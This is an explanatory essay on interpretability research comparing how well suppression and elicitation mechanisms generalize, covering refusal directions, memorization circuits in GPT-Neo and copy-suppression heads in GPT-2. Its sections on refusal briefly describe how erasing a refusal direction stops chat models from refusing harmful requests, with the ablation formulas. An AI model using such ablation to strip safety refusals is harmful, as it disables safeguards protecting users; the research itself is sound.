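# Do suppression mechanisms generalize more robustly than elicitation mechanisms in language models?

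## What suppression and elicitation mean inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Some of its internal parts elicit a given behaviour, such as refusing a request or reciting a passage from the training data, by making it more likely, and others suppress it by making it less likely. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how these networks compute their outputs, look for such parts and weaken or strengthen them to see what changes. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) reported that blocking memorized text carried over between kinds of text better than triggering it did, which raises the question of whether suppression is generally more robust than elicitation. This matters in practice because many safety measures try to stop a model from doing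 something it can already do.

### The parts of a model

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The capital of Texas is", with a logit of 3 for Austin and 1 each for Dallas and Houston. Austin then has a probability of about 79%. If some part of the model lowers Austin's logit by 3, Austin drops to about 16%, and Dallas and Houston rise to about 42% each, even though their logits haven't changed.

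Most current language models are transformers, which are made of stacked layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that begins as a numerical code for the token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it. Attention heads add information from earlier positions in the text, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform each position on its own. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. Because the parts contribute by addition, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measuring their effects in logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

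A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and its activations are the numbers it computes during a run. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Steering leaves the weights alone and edits the activations while the model runs. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Weights to Activations* that steering is easy to undo because its effect ends when the editing stops, whereas fine-tuning is hard to reverse.

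Steering relies on the idea that a model represents many concepts as directions. A direction is a fixed vector in the residual stream along which some property varies, so that activations lie further along it when, say, a request is harmful. This idea is an approximation that fails for some concepts, such as the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*). Other researchers look for circuits instead. A circuit is a small set of connections between heads and MLP layers that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task, even when the experimenter corrupts all the others.

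### Why the behaviour has to come first

A suppression mechanism is an internal part of a model whose activity makes a given behaviour less likely, and an elicitation mechanism is one whose activity makes a given behaviour more likely. Either can be an attention head, a circuit, a direction or a group of weights.

Whether a mechanism counts as suppression or elicitation depends on which behaviour is being described. For example, the refusal direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that erasing this direction stops chat models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.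 The same direction is therefore an elicitation mechanism if the behaviour is refusing and a suppression mechanism if the behaviour is answering.

Any mechanism can be described as either suppression or elicitation in this way, because probabilities add up to one, so making one answer less likely makes something else more likely. A general claim that suppression generalizes more robustly than elicitation would then contradict itself, because the same vector would count as both. A fair comparison has to fix the behaviour and compare what makes it less likely with what makes it more likely. It also helps to consider how specific the behaviour is, since "not answering" covers silence, a change of subject and gibberish, while "politely refusing and giving a reason" covers a small set of texts.

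The word "suppress" can also mislead, because an experimenter can reduce refusals either by weakening a part of the model that elicits them or by strengthening a part that suppresses them. Erasing the refusal direction does the first. If the erasure works in many languages, that is evidence that the elicitation mechanism operates in all of them. So how widely an intervention blocks a behavior doesn't establish how widely a suppression mechanism generalizes, and it can even be evidence that an elicitation mechanism generalizes widely.

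### Deleting a direction and adding one

Much of the evidence comes from three short formulas. Write *h* for the residual-stream vector at some layer and position. The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means:

*d* = (average *h* on harmful requests) − (average *h* on harmless requests)

Dividing *d* by its length gives a vector *r* of length 1. The experimenter chooses the two groups. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts requests that the model refused with those it did not, which may differ from the split between harmful and harmless requests.

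Directional ablation deletes whatever part of *h* lies along *r*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*r*·*h*)*r*

Here *r*·*h* is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it measures how far *h* extends along *r*. Activation addition pushes *h* along *r* by a chosen amount α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between ablation and addition, though real models have thousands of dimensions. If *h* = (3, 4), *r* = (1, 0) and α = 2, the dot product of *h* and *r* is 3, so ablation gives (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Addition gives (3, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4).

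Suppose the experimenter got the sign wrong and used *r* = (−1, 0). Ablation still gives (0, 4), because the two minus signs cancel, but addition gives (1, 4), which is a push the wrong way. Now take a second prompt that starts at (0, 4). Ablation leaves both prompts at (0, 4), while addition with the original *r* sends the first to (5, 4) and the second to (2, 4). Both methods require the right line through the space, but addition also requires the right sign and a strength that suits the prompt.

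That strength has to be tuned. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for the smallest α that brought refusals of harmful requests to at least 90% without too many refusals of benign ones, settling on 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. Their ablation had no strength to set. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α grows, and they found the same pattern in real language models. The α at the peak varies by prompt, so an α that works well on English requests may be too weak or too strong on other requests, even if the direction is right.

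So ablation may transfer more easily than addition for a reason unrelated to how the model organises its behaviour. Ablation also changes more of the network. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer but added it at only one. Repeating the ablation does no harm because deleting a component twice has the same effect as deleting it once, whereas repeated additions accumulate.

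Ablation implicitly assumes that zero along the direction means "absent". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations often lie far from zero. Suppose harmless requests in the example average 2 on the first coordinate. Then (0, 4) is an unusual state for the model, and (2, 4) is the sensible target. Marshall and colleagues therefore add the average back after ablation. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, plain ablation produced nonsense, while the corrected version produced fluent text.

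Ablation also has the practical advantage of being linear, so an engineer can build it into the weight matrices once and get the same effect on every later run. Glass and colleagues note that a fixed addition cannot be built into the matrices this way. To strengthen a behaviour permanently, they instead scale up the activation's existing component along *r*, using *h*′ = *h* + *a*(*r*·*h*)*r*, where *a* sets the degree of scaling. With *r* = (1, 0) and *a* = 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), but (0, 4) does not change, because scaling cannot create a behaviour that has no component in the activation.

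### Noising and denoising

Circuit research mostly uses a different tool, activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If we treat the Colosseum prompt as the normal one, noising means running it while overwriting one part's activation with the value from the Louvre run. If the model stops answering "Rome", that part was necessary. Denoising means running the Louvre prompt with an activation pasted in from the Colosseum run. If the model then answers "Rome", the pasted activation was sufficient.

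Noising and denoising can each either suppress or elicit a behavior, depending on which input the experimenter treats as normal. Lasy and colleagues built two sets of paired prompts. In one set the altered prompts lead to the memorized token, so noising promotes memorized text, and in the other set noising removes it. The effect also depends on what the noised part does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently lower a model's performance on a task, and noising one of these heads improves performance.

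Noising and denoising are also asymmetric. If a part C responds only when A and B are both active, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other still carries the altered value. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising only one changes nothing. Experiments that change one part at a time will therefore make a behaviour look easy to block and hard to trigger if it depends on several parts together, and hard to block and easy to trigger if it has built-in backups. Either result reflects how that behaviour is wired and is weak evidence about suppression in general.

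### Reach, durability, removal and installation

"Robust" can mean two things here. Reach is how widely a mechanism or intervention works across topics, languages, tasks or models that it was not derived from. Durability is how well its effect survives later changes to the model's weights, such as fine-tuning. An intervention can have one without the other. To test durability, Glass and colleagues build a steering edit into a model's weights, fine-tune the model on ordinary data, and check whether the new behaviour is still there. Testing the same edit in ten languages would measure its reach, not its durability.

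Experiments also differ in whether they test removal, which means stopping what the model was about to do, or installation, which means making it do a specific other thing coherently. Many different disruptions can remove a behavior, but installing one requires a specific change. In the Texas example, subtracting 3 points from Austin removes that answer and leaves Dallas and Houston tied. Installing Houston while Austin stays at 3 requires adding more than 2 points to the Houston token alone.

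Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured how large the gap can be between removing an answer and installing a new one. They gave a small model, Gemma-2-2B, prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and tried to swap the answer for another state's capital by weakening internal features tied to the original state and strengthening features tied to the target. When they used random features instead, equal in number and spread over the same layers, the original answer still disappeared in 83.4% of the swaps, but the target appeared in only 4.6%. With the meaningful features, the figures were 92.8% and 31.4%, and the most common result was that generic or incoherent text replaced the old answer. Choosing the best subset of features and the best strength for each pair of states raised the success rate to 72.8%.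 Installing an answer is therefore possible, but it takes the right features and a search, while almost any large disturbance can remove one. A suppression method that works in every context may do so by damaging the model's processing generally.

The gap is less regular in Rosser's *Gradient Atoms* (2026). Rosser extracted directions in the weights of a fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B model and used them to try to increase and decrease each of five behaviours. The figures are the percentage of test responses that showed the behaviour.

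| Behaviour | Before | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 39 | 0 | 51 |
| Asking for missing input | 50 | 0 | 55 |
| Numbered lists | 58 | 8 | 59 |
| Bulleted lists | 33 | 0 | 94 |
| Code blocks | 42 | 28 | 58 |

Three of the five behaviours fell much more under suppression than they rose under amplification. Rosser suggests that suppressing a behaviour requires disrupting one pathway, while amplifying it requires overcoming many competing alternatives. Bulleted lists do not fit that account well, and code blocks changed about equally in both directions. Numbered lists may also have had little room to rise, since only about 60% of the test questions invited them.

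Refusal adds a complication because the model has to compose the refusal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore score the loss of the correct answer and the appearance of a coherent refusal separately in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*. An experiment that compares removing an answer with installing a refusal changes both the behaviour and the difficulty of the task.

To test the question, an experimenter chooses a behaviour, such as refusing, and uses the same data, such as English requests about weapons, to derive one intervention that makes refusals rarer and one that makes them more common. The experimenter tunes both with equal care, applies them unchanged to requests in other languages and on other subjects, and records how much of the possible change each achieves while the output stays coherent. If the model refuses 60% of the new requests without intervention, a fall to 15% is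 three quarters of the possible decrease, and a rise to 70% is one quarter of the possible increase. Suppression generalizes more widely if its share shrinks less than elicitation's between the original requests and the new ones, if this holds for many behaviours, and if random interventions of the same size do not produce the same pattern. To support a claim about mechanisms, the experimenter must also identify the part of the model that each intervention acts on and whether that part raises or lowers the behaviour. To test durability, the experimenter fine-tunes the model and measures everything again.

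## Blocking and triggering memorized text in GPT-Neo

A language model has memorized a passage from its training data if, given the opening, it continues the passage word for word. Lasy and colleagues looked for the parts responsible in GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model. The model learned from the Pile, a public collection of text, so they could check its output against the originals. They then used the same internal connections to block recitation and to trigger it, first on Wikipedia articles and then on computer code, emails and web pages.

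### From divergence points to circuits

Lasy and colleagues took about 16 million extracts of 100 tokens from the Wikipedia part of the Pile. They gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each and kept the 4,047 extracts whose remaining 50 tokens it reproduced exactly. Then they shortened each opening until the model's continuation diverged from the memorized text. They detected the divergence with BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. At the divergence point, the model's highest-ranked token leads to a new text, but supplying one more token of the original would make the model continue with the memorized text.

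Lasy and colleagues built two sets of prompt pairs for patching. The "memorization decision" pairs concern the token that starts a recitation. For example, after a shortened biography of a South Korean fencer, the model's top choice is "who", while the memorized article has a full stop there. In the matching prompt, about a South Korean sprinter, the model does predict a full stop. Copying activations from the sprinter prompt into the fencer prompt should therefore push the model towards the memorized text.

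The "branch comparison" pairs start one token later, when the text has either matched the memorized text or diverged from it. One memorized article continues with "is a Pakistani field", after which the model predicts "hockey". On its own, the model writes "is a Pakistani politician" and then predicts "who". Copying activations from the politician prompt into the field prompt should block "hockey", and the reverse should trigger it.

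The model has roughly 32,500 connections between its parts, and patching them one by one would take a separate run for each. Lasy and colleagues instead estimated every effect at once with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients:

estimated effect of a connection = (*z*′ − *z*) × *g*

Here *z* and *z*′ are the signals that the connection carries on the two prompts. The gradient *g* measures how much the model's score changes per unit change in the signal. If the signal differs by 2 and the score changes by 0.5 per unit, the estimated effect is 1. A gradient taken at a single point can be zero even where a larger change in the signal would affect the score, so the method averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts (five in this study). The result is still an approximation, and Lasy and colleagues did not repeat the search with direct patching.

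They ranked the connections by estimated effect and searched for the smallest set that did at least 85% of what patching the whole model would do. They called this share faithfulness:

faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

In this formula, *m* is the result after patching the circuit, *b*′ is the result with no patching, and *b* is the result after patching everything. A score of 0 means patching the circuit had no effect, and a score of 1 means it had the same effect as patching everything. The smallest circuit for the branch comparison pairs had 14 connections, while the smallest for the memorization decision pairs had 141, or 0.43% of the model's connections. Random sets of connections scored close to zero, so blocking recitation depended on which connections were patched.

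The 141-connection circuit also worked on the branch comparison pairs, where it reduced how often the memorized token came first from 97% to 13%. The 14-connection circuit did worse on the memorization decision pairs, with a faithfulness of 0.41. Lasy and colleagues concluded that a circuit that can start a recitation can also keep it going, but that a circuit that only keeps it going cannot start one.

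### Code, emails and web pages

Lasy and colleagues tested how far both circuits generalize by applying them unchanged to branch comparison pairs from three other parts of the Pile: GitHub code, emails from the energy company Enron, and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the memorized token first.

| | GitHub | Enron emails | Common Crawl |
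|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized path, no patching | 77.6 | 86.4 | 90.5 |
| Blocked with 14 connections | 10.2 | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| Blocked with 141 connections | 9.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Model's own path, no patching | 9.9 | 19.6 | 5.2 |
| Triggered with 14 connections | 31.5 | 22.8 | 23.8 |
| Triggered with 141 connections | 50.0 | 51.5 | 47.4 |

Blocking worked almost everywhere, while triggering brought the memorized token to the top about half the time at best. Lasy and colleagues therefore concluded that mechanisms for preventing recitation of memorized text work across kinds of text, whereas inducing it depends more on context. They suggested that blocking might work simply by promoting other tokens, and that different kinds of text might start recitation through different mechanisms.

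How weak triggering appears depends partly on which figures one reads. Lasy and colleagues illustrate the weakness with the rise from 5.2% to 23.8% on Common Crawl. That result comes from the 14-connection circuit, and the larger circuit reached 47.4%. Their appendix gives still lower values, such as 10.68% for GitHub, but these are accuracies for the alternative token. The table in the same appendix lists 50.04% for the memorized token.

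The memorization decision pairs were not run on the other texts for lack of computing power. "Triggering" therefore means returning the model to a memorized passage just after it has left it. It is unknown whether the circuit could start a recitation in code or emails.

### Removal and installation in the same experiment

The comparison between blocking and triggering is uneven because blocking only has to remove the memorized token from first place, whatever replaces it, while triggering has to put that particular token there.

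Each patch should remove one token and install another. Blocking should replace "hockey" with "who", and triggering should do the reverse. Lasy and colleagues published accuracies for both tokens, so the two patches can be compared separately on removal and installation. The percentages below are calculated from those accuracies and do not appear in the paper. Each is the share of the full-model change that the 141-connection circuit achieved. On GitHub, for example, blocking raised the alternative token from 10.89% to 58.02%, while patching the whole model would have raised it to 85.49%. The share is (58.02 − 10.89) / (85.49 − 10.89), or 63%.

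| Text | Blocking: memorized token removed | Blocking: alternative installed | Triggering: alternative removed | Triggering: memorized token installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 100% | 60% | 99% | 66% |
| GitHub | 101% | 63% | 100% | 59% |
| Enron emails | 124% | 62% | 96% | 48% |
| Common Crawl | 100% | 51% | 96% | 49% |

Blocking and triggering both remove the old token almost completely, but install the new one only about half to two thirds of the way. This large gap between removal and installation also appears in experiments on refusal. It explains why Lasy and colleagues found high faithfulness even where triggering looked weak. They scored blocking by the fall of the memorized token and triggering by the fall of the alternative, so both scores measured removal.

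Most of the shortfall in triggering was present even on Wikipedia, where the circuit installed the memorized token only 66% of the way, 34 points short. On the other texts the average was 52%, or 48 points short, so the move away from Wikipedia accounts for about 14 of those 48 points. Installing the alternative token worked about equally well on Wikipedia (60%) and elsewhere (59% on average). These results give some support to the view that triggering depends more on context, but they rest on three collections of text and one model, with no published margins of error.

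The 14-connection circuit's results were more erratic. On the emails, it installed 5% of the possible gain for the memorized token and 67% for the alternative token. The corresponding shares were 32% and 34% on GitHub, and 22% and 17% on Common Crawl. The emails are therefore the best evidence for the original claim, but the other two collections show no similar gap. Lasy and colleagues also tested a 332-connection circuit, but only on Wikipedia. It did better on the memorized token, installing 89% of the possible gain, compared with 79% for the alternative.

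Blocking also often failed to return the model to its own preferred text. After blocking with 141 connections, the model's top choice was neither the memorized token nor the alternative in at least 33% of GitHub cases, 39% of email cases and 50% of Common Crawl cases. With 14 connections, the figure for Common Crawl was at least 78%. This counts against the idea that blocking works mainly by promoting the alternative. When Lasy and colleagues used cruder patches, replacing the 14 connections' signals with zeros or averages, the memorized token came first in at most 0.05% of Wikipedia cases. They attribute this to activations unlike those the model normally produces, so these patches probably stopped the recitation by disrupting the model's behavior in general.

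The logits on the memorization decision pairs show the same split. Lasy and colleagues found a second circuit, with 141 connections, from the branch comparison pairs and applied it to the memorization decision pairs. The patch should have raised the memorized token's logit from 11.66 to 13.74 and lowered the alternative's from 13.02 to 9.40. It lowered the alternative's to 9.01 but raised the memorized token's only to 11.78. The memorized token went from 1.36 points behind to 2.77 ahead, almost entirely because the alternative's logit fell. Logits from different runs are only roughly comparable, since adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

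The sizes of the circuits also fit this. The trigger circuit needed 141 or 332 connections when the search scored the memorized token's lead over the alternative, but between 1,923 and 3,769 when it scored the memorized token's own logit.

These results also don't compare suppression mechanisms with elicitation mechanisms, because blocking and triggering used the same connections. On a memorized path, these connections carry signals that support the memorized token, so they are an elicitation mechanism for recitation. Blocking worked on code, emails and web pages, and as with erasing the refusal direction, this success is evidence that an elicitation mechanism generalizes broadly.

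### Why producing a token takes more than stopping it

One possible explanation is the way signals combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them.

Suppose three signals support a memorized token. One might reflect a rare name in the opening, another might reflect the format of a Wikipedia biography, and the third might reflect the last word. All three are present on the memorized path and absent on the other path. An experimenter can patch any one, any two or all three, which gives seven possible patches.

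With an AND gate, all seven patches block the token, because removing any one signal is enough. Only the patch that supplies all three signals triggers it. With an OR gate, one patch blocks the token and all seven trigger it. For the ADDER gate, suppose that each signal adds 1 to the token's logit and that the rival token's logit is 1.5. A patch must then remove at least two signals to block the token, or supply at least two to trigger it.

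| Gate | Patches that block | Patches that trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| OR | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| ADDER | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

A circuit that contains only two of the three inputs to an AND gate can always block the gate's output but never trigger it. If the alternative token also depends on several signals together, it will be just as hard to install, which roughly matches the recalculated figures. On this account, larger circuits should also install better, because they include more of the required inputs. On Wikipedia, increasing the circuit from 141 to 332 connections did raise installation in both directions.

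The result also depends on where the experimenter patches. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" forward, and a neuron responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace". Patching in only the head's output does not restore "Prize", but patching in the neuron's output does, because the neuron has already combined the two words. Triggering is therefore hard only when the experimenter supplies some of the inputs but not the result computed from them.

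It is not known whether recitation in GPT-Neo depends on AND gates. Chen and colleagues looked for AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". Removing one connection from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one from an OR gate did little. The AND gates tended to join different functions, and the OR gates joined several routes to the same function. But the ADDER gates contributed most to the output, and in the example above an ADDER gate is as easy to trigger as to block.

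The search method can also miss parts of a circuit. Chen and colleagues show that searches based on noising recover complete AND gates but miss some or all of the connections in OR gates. Simple gradient estimates miss all of these OR connections, though Lasy and colleagues used a method that averages over several steps, which may reduce the problem. If the circuit had left out important backup routes, they should have kept the recitation going despite the blocking. Blocking succeeded, which suggests that these tokens had few effective backups.

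Exact recitation requires every token to be right, so a single wrong token is enough to interrupt it. If an intervention could trigger each memorized token with 90% reliability, independently of the others, it would produce a whole 50-token passage only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the time. Lasy and colleagues measured one token at a time, so their results probably understate how much harder it is to trigger a whole passage than to interrupt one.

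### How the model stores a passage

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, had already studied memorization in GPT-Neo-125M and reached what looks like the opposite result. They compared 442 memorized paragraphs from the Pile with 12,422 non-memorized ones. In samples of both, they replaced each token of the opening in turn with a random one and let the model continue. On average, this changed the memorized continuations less than the others, but some memorized paragraphs depended on a single distinctive word. In one, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, reduced the number of matching tokens by 45 out of 50.

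Lasy and colleagues say this result contradicts their own finding that memorized text is easier to remove than to induce. But both findings can be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Stoehr and colleagues compared disrupting memorized text with disrupting ordinary text, while Lasy and colleagues compared disrupting memorized text with creating it. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) measured a difference that could explain why memorized text is more stable. In two larger models, the top token led the runner-up by about 8 or 9 logits on memorized text and by about 2 on other text, so it takes a much larger disturbance to change the top token on memorized text.

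Lasy and colleagues also write that memorized passages were hard to alter by changing the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Stoehr and colleagues in fact found that training only those weights for ten steps stopped recitation at least as effectively as training all the weights, and did less damage to other text. Training a random 0.1% of weights did not work. They had difficulty removing memorized text while leaving everything else unchanged. They also found it harder to train the model to replace memorized continuations with other plausible text than to make it unlearn them. So installing a behavior was harder than removing one here too, even though the experimenters changed weights instead of activations.

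The model can depart from a memorized passage at one point and still reproduce the rest. After one change to the opening of a newsletter sign-up notice, the model wrote "03" instead of "three actions" and then continued with the memorized text exactly as before.

To reconcile the two studies, Lasy and colleagues propose that a small trigger circuit controls when the model recites and is easy to disrupt, while the memorized text is spread through the model and is hard to change. They therefore suggest that safeguards target the trigger. Stoehr and colleagues found one plausible piece of such a trigger, an attention head in a low layer that attends mostly to the rarest words in the opening. They speculate that the model may use a passage's rare words to identify and retrieve it.

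The evidence for scattered storage is stronger than the evidence for a compact trigger. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) continued training open Pythia models in two versions that differed only in whether the training data included certain new texts. It then copied activations from a 160-million-weight model that had memorized the texts into the version that had never seen them. Copying from the last layer usually produced the next memorized token. Copying from elsewhere sometimes produced one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the copied activations that produced a memorized token still did so when the receiving model used its own weights for part of the computation.

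The twin also predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens without any help. Huang and colleagues infer that a model memorizes information about some of a passage's tokens and fills in the rest with its ordinary ability to continue text. They found no single state in the opening that carried the whole passage, and they describe the trigger as a set of states spread over many tokens. *Guess or Recall? (2025)* also describes memorized paragraphs as depending on many triggers. These findings are compatible with a circuit of 14 connections if the circuit controls only the next step of a recitation.

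Huang and colleagues examined rare sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model seemed to have memorized, and found that 54% were template text whose variable parts were already in the prompt. The sports biographies that Lasy and colleagues use as examples follow a similar template, so GPT-Neo may be able to predict some of the study's 4,047 passages without having memorized them.

Different prompts can trigger the same memorized passage, so blocking recitation from one prompt may not block it from others. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-125M after unlearning, which is training that reduced its recitation of particular passages. They prompted it with about 1,000 variants of each passage's opening. Some variants shifted where the opening began or ended, and others replaced words with similar ones. After one form of unlearning, the model produced 19 matching tokens on average from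 the original opening and 35 from the most successful shifted opening. For two of the three methods they tested, using the variants raised the share of passages that the model could still recite in full from 22% to 56%. Lasy and colleagues varied the kind of text but didn't try different prompts for the same passage, so they may have overestimated how widely blocking works.

Removing a memorized answer sometimes leads the model to give a correct one. *Reason to Rote (2025)* compares models before and after they memorized faulty training examples in an arithmetic task. Patching in activations from before the memorization sharply reduced the memorized answers and restored accuracy on other problems to 100%. The model could still do the arithmetic, so it could produce a correct answer once the memorized one was suppressed.

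### Memorized text in larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full test, with blocking and triggering on several kinds of text, in a larger model. Several later studies cover parts of it.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested blocking in GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and in Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. They switched off attention heads that a model could lose without predicting ordinary text any worse. In GPT-2-XL, removing 729 of 1,200 heads cut the number of recited sequences from 5,540 to 473 when the model was given the first 32 tokens of a sequence and had to recite the next 32. Its predictions improved slightly on the text used to choose the heads. Choosing heads with a different benchmark gave a different set, and removing that set also cut recitation sharply, which suggests that many heads contribute to recitation.

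Removing 729 heads at random reduced recitation even further, to 330 sequences, but it raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 10 to 147. The study therefore confirms that blocking works in larger models, and shows that general damage can easily be mistaken for blocking. It did not test triggering.

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, come closer to comparing removal with installation. For each of 634 passages that OLMo-7B could recite closely, they made up to five small edits to what individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream. Some edits suppressed the memorized token and others promoted a substitute. They then generated 21 continuations and counted the passage as recoverable if any of them came close to the original.

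| Edit | Passages still recoverable |
|---|---|
| Lower the memorized token | 24% |
| Raise the model's next-best token | 28% |
| Raise the token that ends a text | 18% |
| Raise a token made of asterisks | 99% |

Promoting a token the model already favoured blocked recitation almost as well as demoting the memorized one. Promoting asterisks, which rarely belong in the passage, had almost no effect. This may be because it is hard to make the model produce an unlikely token, but the editing method also moves some tokens much less than others, whatever the context. Promoting the end token worked mainly by cutting the output short, which happened in 90% of cases. All four figures measure only whether the memorized text disappeared, not how often the substitute replaced it.

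The same experiment also tested whether any disturbance can stop a recitation. When Hakimi and colleagues edited random neurons instead, every passage remained recoverable. However, making the memorized token less likely also spoiled 19% of the model's correct predictions in other contexts that needed the same tokens. Part of its effect therefore came from making certain words less likely everywhere, which is undesirable in a safeguard.

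In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) scaled a selected group of MLP neurons in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and either amplified or suppressed the performance that came from memorized answers, depending on the scaling factor. This mathematics model had apparently memorized the answers to some benchmark questions. Its scores rose even when further training rewarded it at random or for wrong answers, and they trace much of the rise to a trigger for memorized answers in layers 18 to 20. Triggering a mathematics answer requires far fewer correct tokens than triggering a 50-token passage.

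None of these experiments tested whether a circuit still blocks or triggers recitation after further training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the circuits for several tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They found that the set of important connections changed, especially those involving attention heads, even for tasks the model had already mastered. Blocking the connections that carry recitation now could therefore stop working after fine-tuning, even if the model still has the text memorized.

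## Attention heads, neurons and circuits that inhibit by default

Lasy and colleagues blocked recitation by interfering with connections that support it, so their experiment mostly tested how broadly an elicitation mechanism generalizes. Language models also develop parts that lower the scores of particular outputs during ordinary training on text, before they are trained to refuse harmful requests. These parts allow a more direct test of whether suppression mechanisms generalize more broadly than elicitation mechanisms. Some of them work on almost any text, but so do some of the parts that promote outputs.

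### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They found that this head, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), mainly stops the model from repeating words. For example, given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 then attends to the "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

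The head responds whenever earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, so it can work on any subject and needs no information about the proverb. McDougall and colleagues checked this in the model's weights by calculating the head's effect for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when attending to it. On real web text, this happened in 78.2% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

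They also measured how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the model's predictions with the normal ones, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Across a large sample of web text, this moved the predictions 23.1% as far from normal as deleting the head's whole direct effect did, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of the effect. This figure describes one head's contribution and does not mean that the head prevents 76.9% of copying.

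Even when the text is a repeated sequence of random tokens, L10H7 lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition, and it does so more than any other head in the model. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in the Pythia models, but did not work out in detail how those heads operate.

### Self-repair

Copy suppression complicates ablation, the usual way of measuring what a part does. When an experimenter removes one part, later parts often change their output and make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3.

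McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair in GPT-2 Small on sentences that name two people and then repeat one name. In one, John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the model should answer "John". Three heads copy "John" to the output, and L10H7 and a second suppressing head, L11H10, partly counteract them. Removing the three copying heads leaves less for the suppressing heads to suppress, so they subtract less from "John", which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which copy names more strongly once the three copying heads are removed.

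Self-repair can therefore make an elicitation mechanism look weaker than it is. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a token's logit and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the copying head lowers the logit by only 2, because the suppression disappears too. Suppression mechanisms can also look weaker than they are. When McDougall and colleagues removed L10H7, L11H10 often made up for part of the lost suppression. Ranking components by the damage their removal causes can wrongly favor either kind of mechanism.

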